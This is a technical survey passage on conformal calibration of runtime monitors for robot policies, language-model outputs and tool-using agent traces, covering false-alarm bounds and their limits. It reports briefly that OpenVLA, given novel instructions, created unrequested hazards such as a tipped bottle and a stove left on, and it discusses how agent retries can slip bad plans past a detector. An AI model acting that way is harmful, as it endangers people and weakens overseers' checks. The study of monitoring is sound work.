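Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing at random gives 50%. With the best candidate score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. An engineer couldn't identify the best score without first collecting failures, so a single score chosen in advance would do somewhat worse. logpZO was the most consistent score, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on hardware.

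If the monitor met its 5% target for false stops, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that it caught 57% of failures. The share of alarms that are correct would depend on how often the policy fails. The can policy succeeded in 98% of runs under familiar conditions. In 1,000 such runs, the monitor would stop about 49 successful runs and 11 failing ones, so about four out of five alarms would be false. For the nut policy, which succeeded in 90% of runs, fewer than half of the alarms would be false.

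Alarms often came at sensible moments, such as when the nut slipped from the gripper or the hammer fell between the two arms. logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step to compute. STAC, an earlier monitor that generates 256 possible action sequences at each step and checks whether they agree with the previous step's, took 1.45 seconds. In simulation it usually raised its alarm after an average successful run would have finished. Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes responded more to simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than to the camera images.

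The hardware guarantee was weaker than the nominal 5% implies, because only 12 to 23 successful runs set the width of each band. With 12 runs, even a band above all of them has an average false alarm rate of up to 1 in 13 (7.7%). With 23 runs, the average is at most 4.2%, but one band in ten would have an actual rate above 9.5%. Xu and colleagues found that changing α had little effect on the hardware results, since with so few runs many values of α give the same threshold.

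### A green towel and a crumpled one

Xu and colleagues then changed the starting conditions on the physical robots. For the folding task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. For the spill, they replaced the white or grey towels from the demonstrations with a green one. When they kept the bands from familiar conditions, most scores became less accurate, and at times the monitor flagged nearly every run, including runs that went on to succeed.

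The bound on false stops doesn't apply to runs with a green towel, because they aren't exchangeable with runs with a white one. One policy still succeeded in 76% of 50 runs with the green towel, so a monitor that stopped every run would have prevented 38 successes.

Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms may have been reasonable, because the successful runs were often slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. The alarms are also correct if the aim is to detect novelty, since no demonstrator had used a green towel. But they don't show whether the policy can handle a novel situation.

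Recalibrating on successful runs under the new conditions restores the bound, and Xu and colleagues also tested bands calibrated this way. But the robot must first complete the task several times without a valid monitor. In simulation, the original bands still worked well after the camera jumped, so recalibration wasn't necessary. The hardware policies were more sensitive to the changes in their surroundings. An engineer can't tell which case applies without trying the robot in the new setting.

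### FIPER: two alarms that must agree

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a monitor meant to distinguish harmless novelty from impending failure. It raises an alarm only if both the robot's observations look unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action seems uncertain. FIPER measures unfamiliarity by applying random network distillation to the policy's internal summary of the camera images and joint positions.

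To measure uncertainty, FIPER generates between 30 and 256 possible action sequences from the same observation. It divides space into small cells, counts how many of the predicted gripper positions fall into each, and computes the entropy −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the share of positions in a cell. If half the sequences go left around an obstacle and half go right, and the sequences within each half agree closely, the entropy is only 1 bit. If they spread evenly over 32 cells, it is 5 bits. The variance could be larger in the first case, even though both routes are good and people demonstrated both. FIPER sums each of its two scores over a short window so that a single odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

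Suppose each score has its own band, with a false alarm probability of at most δ per successful run. The combined alarm can sound only if the action score crosses its band at some step, so its false alarm probability is also at most δ, whether or not the two scores are independent. If the monitor instead raised an alarm whenever either score crossed its band, the union bound would only limit this probability to 2δ.

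Requiring agreement can increase the number of missed failures. If the observation score alone would catch 80% of failures and the action score alone 70%, the combination catches at most 70%, and it catches none if the two scores never cross their bands at the same step. Requiring agreement also misses confident mistakes. If a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen reaches for the wrong object in every generated sequence, its action entropy is low, so FIPER raises no alarm however strange the observations are.

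An engineer could recover some of this lost power by calibrating the combination directly. The monitor would take the smaller of the two standardised excesses at each step, then summarise the run by the maximum of these values. A conformal threshold on that maximum would use the whole allowance of δ, whereas two separate bands usually leave part of it unused.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, in which robots shaped a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair under a table. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. On average, it raised its alarm after 30% of a run's maximum length.

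The 78% comes from a version that sets its threshold separately for each step, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The table compares this version with the alternatives. All figures are averages over the five tasks and over targets δ from 1% to 10%, so the average target was 5.5%.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Bound on false alarms under familiar conditions | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
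|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Band | δ | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores are high | Constant for the whole run | δ | 59% | 13% |
| Both scores are high | Separate for each step | none | 91% | 35% |
| Either score is high | Band | 2δ | 98% | 82% |
| Either score is high | Constant for the whole run | 2δ | 93% | 57% |
| Either score is high | Separate for each step | none | 100% | 95% |

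With the band, FIPER had the same balanced accuracy of 78%, but it caught fewer failures and flagged fewer successful runs. It still flagged about three times as many successful runs as the average target allowed. The tests violated the guarantee's assumptions in two ways. At least half the test runs in each task took place under altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs to train and calibrate the observation score, which makes the calibration scores too low. They acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs.

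The real tasks had only ten calibration runs each. The lowest false alarm rate that a finite constant threshold can guarantee with ten runs is 1 in 11, so only δ = 10% was achievable among the ten targets. A band needs more runs than a constant threshold because some are used to estimate the average and spread.

### Vision-language-action policies on new tasks

A vision-language-action policy generates movements from camera images and a written instruction, so one policy can attempt many tasks. Its monitor will be used on tasks that were absent from calibration. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrated monitors on successful runs of some tasks and tested them on other tasks. Their own monitor computes a score from the policy's internal activations. They train it on labelled successes and failures so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest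 score in a successful one. They acknowledge that exchangeability holds only approximately on new tasks.

They report balanced accuracy, along with a weighted accuracy in which successes and failures count in proportion to their frequency. We can calculate the false alarm rate from these two figures and the share of successful runs. A policy called π₀ succeeded in 84.2% of runs on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. The estimates below assume the same success rate on the new tasks. The target false alarm rate was 20% on average.

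| Monitor | Successful runs flagged, familiar tasks | Successful runs flagged, new tasks | Failures caught, familiar tasks | Failures caught, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 14% | 55% | 71% | 82% |
| logpZO | 14% | 32% | 71% | 68% |
| SAFE | 6% | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 6% | 7% | 83% | 85% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an example lies from the average of the training data, relative to how much the data vary in each direction. SAFE is an earlier monitor that also learns from the policy's internal activations. Park and colleagues gave failure examples to all four monitors, including logpZO, which FAIL-Detect trains without failure examples.

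The trained classifiers stayed within the target on both familiar and new tasks, while the two distance-like scores exceeded it only on new ones. This may be because the classifiers learned what failure looks like, which can carry over to a new task, while a score trained to recognise familiar data rises when the task changes. But conformal calibration can't ensure that what a classifier learned carries over. On VLABench, another set of simulated tasks, the balanced accuracy of Hide-and-Seek with a different policy fell from 86% on familiar tasks to 71% on new ones.

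New scenes can also make a monitor raise too few alarms. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real robot arm facing clutter, new objects, different lighting and new tasks. It measured F1, the harmonic mean of the share of failures caught and the share of alarms that were correct. With the π₀ policy and α = 10%, SAFE had an F1 of 0.17, whereas calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. At that F1, SAFE caught only about a tenth of the failures, unless its alarms were correct less often than random alarms would be.

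SAFECAST adds runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. This raised F1 in the same test to 0.30, which corresponds to catching about a fifth of failures. With another policy, π₀-FAST, F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.69. Adding more kinds of change, such as different lighting and table textures, generally worsened results in simulation.

Calibrating on a mixture of conditions gives a limited guarantee. Suppose a share w of the successful calibration runs comes from cluttered scenes. The overall false alarm rate is at most α, so the rate in cluttered scenes of the same kind is at most α/w. With α = 5% and w = one half, that rate could reach 10% if the other scenes produced no false alarms. If a change is missing from the calibration runs, w is zero and there is no bound. Rajaprakash and colleagues also state that their method doesn't restore the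 formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

False alarm rates can stay near their target when only the wording of the instructions changes. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language-action policies on ten simulated kitchen tasks, with 130 reworded instructions. Their monitor tracks how much of the policy's attention falls on the objects named in the instruction and compares this with a successful run. It aligns the two runs first, so a slower but otherwise similar run doesn't look unusual. It stopped 87% to 100% of failing runs and 3% to 5% of successful ones, against a target false alarm rate of 5%.

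Darwish and colleagues used the same successful runs to estimate normal behaviour and to set the threshold, leaving out one run at a time. They claim no finite-sample bound. The samples were also small. For one policy, OpenVLA, the monitor stopped 3 of 63 successful runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%.

They also wrote 87 new instructions by combining familiar verbs and objects. The robot could have carried out 24 of them, but none of the four policies completed any of the 24, so there were no successful runs from which to measure the rate of false stops.

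In 43 of the 87 runs, OpenVLA instead carried out or visibly attempted one of the tasks from its training. For example, when an instruction mentioned the plate, it handled the bowl, as it would if told to put the bowl on the plate. Such movements could closely match a demonstration even though no demonstration pairs them with that instruction, so a novelty score that leaves out the instruction could be low. In 13 of the runs, the robot also created hazards that nobody had asked for, such as a tipped wine bottle or an unattended stove that it had switched on.

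### Calibrating on examples of danger

The same rank argument can limit missed warnings if the calibration set contains dangerous situations instead of successful runs. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances Using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to driver warnings and robotic grasping. An engineer collects n dangerous situations, scores each by how dangerous it appears, and sets the threshold near the bottom of those scores.

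With 19 dangerous examples, the system could warn whenever a score is at least as high as the lowest of the 19. It would then miss a new dangerous situation only if that situation's score were the lowest of all 20. If the new situation is exchangeable with the 19 examples, the probability of this is at most 1/20, or 5%. In general, a target miss rate of ε requires about 1/ε dangerous examples. Unlike the mixed-sample method for insect surveys, this one requires knowing which examples are dangerous, but it doesn't require an estimate of how common they are.

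Like the mixed-sample method, this one doesn't limit false alarms. Its guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate across the kinds of danger in the calibration set. If 95% of the examples are cars braking ahead and 5% are pedestrians stepping out, a system that catches every braking car but misses every pedestrian has an overall miss rate of 5%. For a kind of danger absent from the examples, the miss rate can be 100%.

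With enough recorded successes and failures, an engineer can use both methods on the same score. The successes give the lowest threshold that keeps false stops at 5%, and the failures give the highest threshold that keeps misses at 5%. If the first is below the second, any threshold between them meets both targets. If it is above, the score doesn't separate successes from failures well enough to meet both with one threshold. The engineer then has to improve the score, accept more errors of one kind, or ask a person to judge runs that score between the two thresholds.

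Setting such a pair of thresholds requires a collection of failures, and Xu et al. and Römer et al. set out to avoid needing one. Deliberately producing failures can damage the robot or its surroundings, and no collection covers every way to fail. A simulator can produce failures easily, but the bound on missed failures then applies to simulated failures, and to real ones only if they produce similar scores.

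## Choosing language-model outputs that match human references

Failures are easier to collect from a language model than from a robot, because a wrong answer in a test damages nothing and people can compare it with a human's answer. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses such comparisons to decide which new outputs to release and which to leave to a human expert. The method limits the false discovery rate, here the expected share of unacceptable outputs among those released. "Alignment" in the title means only that an output meets a criterion the user chose, such as agreement with a doctor's report.

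### Presuming that an output is unacceptable

A novelty test's null hypothesis is that an action is ordinary, and the test flags the action only if its score is evidence against that. If the score is uninformative, nearly all novel actions pass. Conformal Alignment uses the opposite null hypothesis, that an output is unacceptable, and releases the output only if there is evidence that it is acceptable. With an uninformative score, it releases almost nothing unless the share of unacceptable outputs is already below the target.

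Jin and Candès (2022) developed this approach, called conformal selection, in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for tasks such as choosing molecules to test as drugs. Each candidate has its own null hypothesis about its unknown outcome, such as "this molecule is inactive", which may be true for some candidates and false for others.

Jin and Candès also showed why an ordinary conformal guarantee is not enough for choosing candidates. In one dataset, only 3% of the molecules were active against HIV. They computed a conformal prediction set for each molecule, which lists the labels that remain plausible, and picked every molecule whose set contained only "active". The sets contained the true label 90% of the time, yet about 80% of the picks were inactive. When the sets contained the true label 99% of the time, more than 35% of the picks were still inactive. A 10% error rate across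 all molecules allows three times as many errors as there are active molecules, and those errors can all fall among the picks.

### How Conformal Alignment works

The engineer needs prompts with human reference answers that played no part in training the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on these prompts and label each output acceptable or unacceptable by comparing it with the reference.
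2. Split the labelled outputs at random into a training set and a calibration set of size n.
3. Use the training set to fit a predictor that estimates, without seeing the reference, how likely an output is to be acceptable.
4. Give each new output the p-value (1 + number of *unacceptable* calibration outputs with a predicted score at least as high) / (n + 1).
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the batch of p-values and release the outputs it selects.

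A small p-value means that few unacceptable calibration outputs had predicted scores as high as the new output's. To show that the p-value is valid, we keep the predicted score of every unacceptable output and replace the score of every acceptable one with minus infinity. The modified scores are exchangeable if the prompts and references are. When the new output is unacceptable, its p-value is the ordinary conformal p-value of its modified score. The probability that an output is unacceptable and has p ≤ t is therefore at most t.

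This bounds the probability that an output is both unacceptable and has a low p-value. If 20% of all outputs are unacceptable, up to a quarter of those can have p-values of 0.05 or less, since a quarter of 20% is 5%.

### What a 10% certificate means

Suppose the calibration set holds 199 outputs, 60 of them unacceptable, and the model has produced 100 new outputs. For any cutoff on the predicted score, we can use the calibration set to estimate how many unacceptable new outputs score above it.

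| Cutoff | Unacceptable calibration outputs above it | Estimated unacceptable among the 100 new | New outputs above it | Estimated share unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 40 | 7.5% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 19 | 10 | 65 | 15% |

The third column is 100 × (1 + the second column)/200. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in effect picks the lowest cutoff where the last column is within the target. If no cutoff below 0.7 qualifies, it releases 50 outputs, about five of which are unacceptable, and withholds the other 50, about half of which are acceptable.

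The certified 10% is an average over all released outputs. By the same estimates, two of the ten outputs scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 are unacceptable, or 20%, compared with 4% of those scoring above 0.9. A user who receives one of the borderline answers therefore has a higher than 10% chance that it is unacceptable.

The guaranteed error rate is also an average over batches. Even if each of the 50 released outputs independently had a 10% chance of being unacceptable, more than five would be unacceptable in 38% of batches. Song and colleagues extend their bounds on the actual share of errors to conformal selection.

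A chatbot that must decide immediately whether to release each answer gets a weaker guarantee. With a batch of one, the false discovery rate is the probability of releasing an unacceptable answer. If the system releases only 20% of its answers, limiting that probability to 10% still allows half of the released answers to be unacceptable.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, address this by fixing one threshold before use. For each of K candidate thresholds, they count the errors among the calibration answers it would accept and compute an upper confidence bound on its error rate. They then choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target. For the guarantee to hold with confidence 1 − δ, each bound must hold with confidence 1 − δ/K. With 20 candidates, 95% confidence and a 10% target, a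 threshold can qualify only if it accepts at least 57 calibration answers, even if all of them are correct. The paper's printed algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold without dividing δ by K, and the proof does not cover that version.

These guarantees apply only to prompts exchangeable with the calibration prompts. Calibrating on trivia questions, for example, gives no guarantee for medical ones. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among the released outputs also exceeded the target.

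### Results on questions and chest X-rays

Gui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 trivia questions with two language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. They counted an answer as acceptable if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the overlap in word sequence with the reference, was at least 0.3. Their predictor was a logistic regression whose inputs included the model's estimate of the probability that its answer was right and measures of how well 20 answers to the same question agreed.

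Over 500 repetitions, the average false discovery rate stayed within the target at every level from 5% to 95%. About a quarter of LLaMA's answers were unacceptable, and at a 5% target the method released up to half of the acceptable ones. For a batch of 500 questions, that means up to about 190 acceptable answers and at most about ten unacceptable ones. About half of OPT's answers were unacceptable, and at the same target the method released almost none. Relying on the model's stated confidence alone exceeded the target and released fewer of the acceptable answers.

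Part of the difference between the models is unavoidable. Kotte gives the smallest share of outputs that any method must withhold to bring an error rate μ down to a target α:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Even with a perfect predictor, the method must withhold at least 21% of LLaMA's outputs and 47% of OPT's. The formula follows from releasing every good answer and then adding bad ones until they make up a fraction α of the released answers. In the example with 199 calibration outputs, about 30% of outputs were unacceptable, so the minimum is 22%. The method withheld 50% because its predictor was imperfect.

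Gui and colleagues report that a few hundred labelled examples are enough for fairly high power. But they used only 30% of the examples for calibration, so 100 examples leave 30 calibration outputs, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/31. For a batch of 500 at a 5% target, the procedure must release either at least 323 outputs or none. With 2,000 examples, that minimum falls to 17.

They also tested model-written chest X-ray reports. A program converted each report and a radiologist's report on the same image into 14 yes-or-no findings. The model's report counted as acceptable if at least 12 findings matched, so it could be wrong about two. The error rate again stayed within the target, with lower power than on the trivia questions. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing label with a graded harm L between 0 and 1, such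 as a weighted count of wrong findings. The method uses the calibration data to compute a non-negative number E for each output, such that the average of L × E is at most 1. If the system releases an output only when E ≥ 1/α, the harm it releases is never more than α × L × E, so the average harm per output considered is at most α. A second version limits the average harm per released report. Both versions stayed close to their targets on the X-ray task with only 100 calibration reports.

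Later studies applied the reversed null to newer models. In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) selected answers to competition mathematics problems at a 5% target. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the method kept 95% of the correct answers, while the best alternative kept 43%. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on harder problems, 4.7% of the selected answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% for a method without a guarantee. Huang and colleagues divide by the number of wrong calibration answers instead of the number of all calibration answers, and relax the Benjamini–Hochberg limits in the same proportion. These changes cancel, so their procedure is the same as Conformal Alignment except for a random draw that breaks ties. The high power comes from an accurate model and an informative score.

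A model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much the method can release. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick were about equally accurate at extracting findings from radiology reports, but Llama needed far fewer rejections at the same target because its confidence better separated correct extractions from incorrect ones. The models were overconfident on these reports and underconfident on drug labels, so a threshold chosen on one kind of text would not suit the other.

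### Acceptable answers and human answers

Conformal Alignment aims to release acceptable outputs, whether or not a person would have produced them. Ideally, it would withhold "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, because that answer is wrong, and release a correct proof by a route no mathematician would take. An ideal test of membership in the support of human answers would accept "Sydney", because people sometimes give that answer, and might reject the proof, which may lie outside the support.

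The two methods also need different data. A novelty test needs only demonstrations, while Conformal Alignment needs the model's own outputs, including bad ones, with a label for each. When the engineer replaces the model, the human references remain useful, but the old labels apply only to the previous model's outputs.

The certificate depends on the accuracy of the labels. The answer "not Canberra" scores 0.67 against the reference "Canberra" under the usual ROUGE-L formula, well above the cutoff of 0.3, so it would be labelled correct. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the program that labelled the X-ray reports can disagree with human judges. If another model supplies the labels, the certificate covers only agreement with that model's labels. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) has to use estimated labels because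 nobody can observe the true ones, and it establishes control of the false discovery rate only in the limit of large samples.

An engineer could bring the method closer to testing for human behaviour by changing the label. Demonstrators would review several hundred of an agent's proposed actions and mark each one "I might have done this" or "I would not". Conformal selection could then release a set of actions in which, on average, at most 10% are ones the demonstrators would not have taken. This limits the share of unwanted actions among those released, which a novelty test cannot do. But it relies on people's opinions about what they would do, and someone has to collect and label the agent's actions first.

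### Answers that are wrong only for this prompt

An answer can be common overall but out of place for a particular prompt. For example, "Take two tablets with food" is common medical advice, but it would be alarming as a reply to a question about a newborn. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, call such cases conditional novelties. Their null hypothesis is that the answer W, given the circumstances X, follows the same distribution as in the reference data. In one of their examples, a number of bicycle hires that is normal at 8 in the morning would be strange in the middle of the night.

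A score computed from both the prompt and the answer can catch the reply about the newborn. For example, the score could be high when a model trained on human answers assigns the answer a low probability given the prompt. A single threshold still treats prompts unequally. Any particular poem is improbable, even when the prompt asks for a poem, whereas "Canberra" is very probable after a question about Australia's capital. Most false alarms would therefore fall on open-ended prompts, while a wrong but fairly probable answer to a factual question could pass.

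Ideally, the false alarm rate would be 5% for every individual prompt. If a prompt recurs, the engineer can collect at least 19 human answers to it and calibrate on those. For prompts that never repeat exactly, a test that guaranteed this rate for every possible distribution would have no useful power.

The reason is much the same as for a single fixed action. Even if an answer looks very strange, there could be people who always give it in response to a small neighbourhood of prompts that the calibration set almost certainly misses. The test has to allow for such people, so it can't flag the strange answer much more often than an ordinary one.

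*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of compromises between a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds for each prompt. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold vary with features of the prompt and reports that this is more reliable within subgroups than a single threshold.

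### Localized p-values

Wu and colleagues keep the average guarantee and try to make it hold more evenly across circumstances. For each calibration example, they estimate what share of examples in similar circumstances have a lower score, giving more weight to closer ones. They do the same for the new example and then rank its share among the calibration shares. A hire count at 3 a.m. is thus compared mainly with other night-time counts before it enters the overall ranking. The estimate treats the new example exactly like the calibration examples, so the shares are exchangeable and the rank argument applies.

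Looking only at similar circumstances leaves fewer examples to compare, so Wu and colleagues add the other new examples to the estimate, with weights meant to correct for the novelties among them. The p-values then lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on, so they use a modified procedure to control the false discovery rate. That guarantee requires the new examples to have the same mix of circumstances as the calibration examples, which for a chatbot means that users would have to keep asking the same kinds of question.

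The table shows results for a target false discovery rate of 20%, where the score is the distance between the actual and predicted values.

| Dataset | Ordinary p-values: power | Earlier localized p-values: power | New localized p-values: power | New localized p-values: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 57% | 62% | 79% | 15% |
| Bicycle hire | 26% | 39% | 57% | 16% |

These tests suit the method well. Wu and colleagues made the bicycle novelties by adding a quantity to real counts, and defined the unusual houses as those with the highest scores in each type of neighbourhood, cheap or expensive. "Similar circumstances" also depended on a single variable in each dataset, the hour for the bicycle counts and the type of neighbourhood for the houses.

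Prompts are much harder to compare. The estimate becomes accurate only if the distribution of scores changes smoothly with the circumstances. Under the most favourable version of that assumption, and ignoring errors in the weights, the paper's error bound shrinks at best roughly as N^(−1/(2(d+1))), where N is the effective number of examples and d is the number of variables describing the circumstances. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for one variable and about 4 million times as much for ten. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is inefficient in high dimensions, and numerical descriptions of prompts usually have hundreds of dimensions. Smoothness is also doubtful for language, since adding "newborn" to a question about a drug barely changes the text but changes which doses are safe. If the estimate is poor, the p-values remain valid on average but may be no better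 than ordinary ones at finding answers that don't fit the prompt.

### Detectors for agents that use tools

A language-model agent carries out a task by making tool calls, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. Its trace is the record of those calls, often with the agent's reasoning and the tools' replies. Two detectors from 2026 look for anomalies in traces. Both have measured accuracy but no guaranteed error rate.

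Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, took more than 30,000 successful traces and had a language model spoil a copy of each by inserting errors of reasoning or execution, needless loops, or steps where the agent continues although the task is finished or impossible. They then trained Qwen3-4B to judge a trace and name the first bad step. On held-out traces, it had 83% precision, 82% recall and an F1 of 82%. It identified the bad step and its content in 54% of cases, compared with at most 9% for general models without this training. When they left one domain, simulated physical tasks, out of training, F1 on that domain was still 83%, but the score for locating the error fell to 38%.

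In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a much smaller network on ordinary traces alone to recognise whether a plan fits its task and whether its steps follow a familiar order. The network takes 32 milliseconds per trace and had F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two sets with synthetic anomalies. It caught 86% of 3,802 traces from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems, but those two collections contained no normal traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. F1 fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of more than ten.

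The detector's precision depends on how common anomalies are. In the synthetic test, 836 of 1,836 traces were anomalous, and the reported precision of 94% and recall of 91% imply that the detector flagged about 5% of ordinary traces. If only 1% of traces in use were anomalous, then among 10,000 traces it would catch 91 anomalies and raise about 495 false alarms, so its precision would be about 16%. Advani chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data, half of which was anomalous, and this method doesn't limit the false alarm rate on another company's tasks.

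An engineer could put a conformal threshold on either detector. Trajectory Guard already computes a numerical score. TrajAD outputs a verdict in words, so the engineer would use the probability it assigns to the word "Anomaly" as the score. Each tool call depends on the replies to earlier ones, so it makes sense to calibrate on whole tasks, from the user's request to the agent's last action, as FAIL-Detect does with whole runs. A task's novelty score would be the highest score reached during the task.

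Even whole tasks may be too small a unit to treat as exchangeable. Suppose the calibration tasks come from 20 companies, each with its own tools and habits, and the monitor will be used at a new company. Tasks from one company resemble each other, so the new company's tasks are not exchangeable with the pooled ones, but the companies themselves might be exchangeable. Taking one random task from each company gives 20 calibration scores, which is enough for a threshold at 5%. The guarantee then covers one random task at a random new company, and the false alarm rate at any particular company could be much higher.

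A detector calibrated on the agent's own approved work, as FAIL-Detect is on robot runs, tests only for departures from the agent's usual behaviour. Testing for departures from human behaviour would require recordings of people doing the same work with the same tools, and these are scarce.

TrajAD is meant to send the agent back to the step before an error so that it can try again. The new attempt may be better, but retries also make it more likely that the detector will miss a bad plan. If the detector catches a certain kind of bad plan 80% of the time, and the agent makes five independent attempts of that kind, the detector will miss at least one with probability 67%. A threshold calibrated on first attempts does not account for this, so calibration would have to treat a task and all its retries as one unit.

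## ConformalDAgger: a demonstration set that grows when the robot asks for help

A robot that asks a person for help whenever it is unsure collects new demonstrations as it works. Adding them to the calibration set is a problem because they aren't a random sample of human behaviour. They come only from situations where the robot was uncertain, and its own earlier actions led it into those situations.

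Suppose an engineer scores situations by how unfamiliar they are, calibrates on 999 ordinary situations at α = 5%, and has the robot ask for help whenever a score exceeds the threshold. Of the calibration scores, 49 lie above the threshold. Over the next 1,000 ordinary situations, the robot asks about 50 times. If the engineer adds those 50 situations to the calibration set, 99 of its 1,049 scores lie above the old threshold, but only 51 lie above the new one. Those 51 are the highest of all 1,999 scores, so the robot now asks in about 2.6% of ordinary situations, although α is still 5%. Each further update raises the threshold again, and the robot stops asking about some situations that would have prompted a request before.

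### DAgger and compounding mistakes

A policy trained only on demonstrations has seen only the situations its demonstrators got into. One small mistake can take it somewhere they never went, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a policy with error rate ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For example, if ε is 0.1% and the first mistake makes every later action wrong, the policy averages about 5 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound.

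Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the policy act and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. The engineer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats. If some policy can match the expert with error rate ε across all the situations visited, and the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most u of added loss, the extra loss over a task of T steps grows only as uTε. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, cautions that such bounds don't guarantee performance with finite data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) questions whether learning from such answers needs fewer examples than learning from recorded demonstrations alone.

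DAgger also requires an expert answer at every step, so later versions query the expert selectively. SafeDAgger trains a classifier to predict where the policy will depart from the expert. LazyDAgger adds a rule that leaves the expert in control until the policy and the expert agree closely. EnsembleDAgger combines a classifier with several policies and queries the expert when the policies disagree, which roughly approximates Bayesian querying.

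### An interval around the robot's planned action

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, propose ConformalDAgger, which uses the expert's answers to adjust the robot's uncertainty during the task as well as to retrain it afterwards. For an action that is a single number, each step works as follows:

1. The policy plans an action a. The interval from a − q to a + q is meant to contain what the expert would do, where q is an adjustable margin.
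2. The robot may ask for help, with a probability that rises with the width of the interval. The expert may also step in unprompted.
3. If the expert acts, set err to 1 if their action falls outside the interval and 0 if it falls inside. Then change the margin to q + (γ/p)(err − α), where γ is a step size and p is the probability of seeing the expert's action at this step.
4. If the expert doesn't act, leave the margin unchanged.

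After a round of such tasks, the engineer adds the expert's actions to the training data and retrains the policy. Real actions consist of several numbers, each with its own upper and lower margins.

If the expert acts at every step, p is 1. With α = 10%, an error widens the margin by 0.9γ and a correct interval narrows it by 0.1γ, so nine correct intervals reverse the widening from one error. If the expert acts at 20% of steps, dividing by p makes each change five times as large, so the average change per step stays the same. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses similar weights to adjust predicted upper bounds for AI agents when a budget limit sometimes cuts off the observation.

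In simulation, the robot asks for help with probability 1/(1 + e^(−100(w − 0.06))), where w is the overall width of the interval. The probability is 12% at a width of 0.04, 50% at 0.06 and 88% at 0.08. On the physical robot, Zhao and colleagues use a fixed cutoff instead.

### The long-run guarantee

The update comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They adjust the level α used to choose a threshold from past scores, and a run of errors can make their interval infinite. Zhao and colleagues adjust the margin itself, which stays finite.

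Suppose the expert acts at every step and is never more than B away from the robot's plan. A margin above B can't produce an error, so it narrows. A margin below zero always produces one, so it widens. The margin therefore stays between −αγ and B + (1 − α)γ. Adding up all the updates gives

q_(T+1) − q_1 = γ × (number of errors − αT)

and since the left side is bounded,

|average error − α| ≤ (B + γ) / (γT)

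The argument makes no assumption about the data, so it holds even if an opponent chooses every action. With B = 1 and γ = 0.05, the average error is within 2.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, but only within 21 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robot tasks are short. ConformalDAgger also resets the margin at the start of each round, so the step count restarts.

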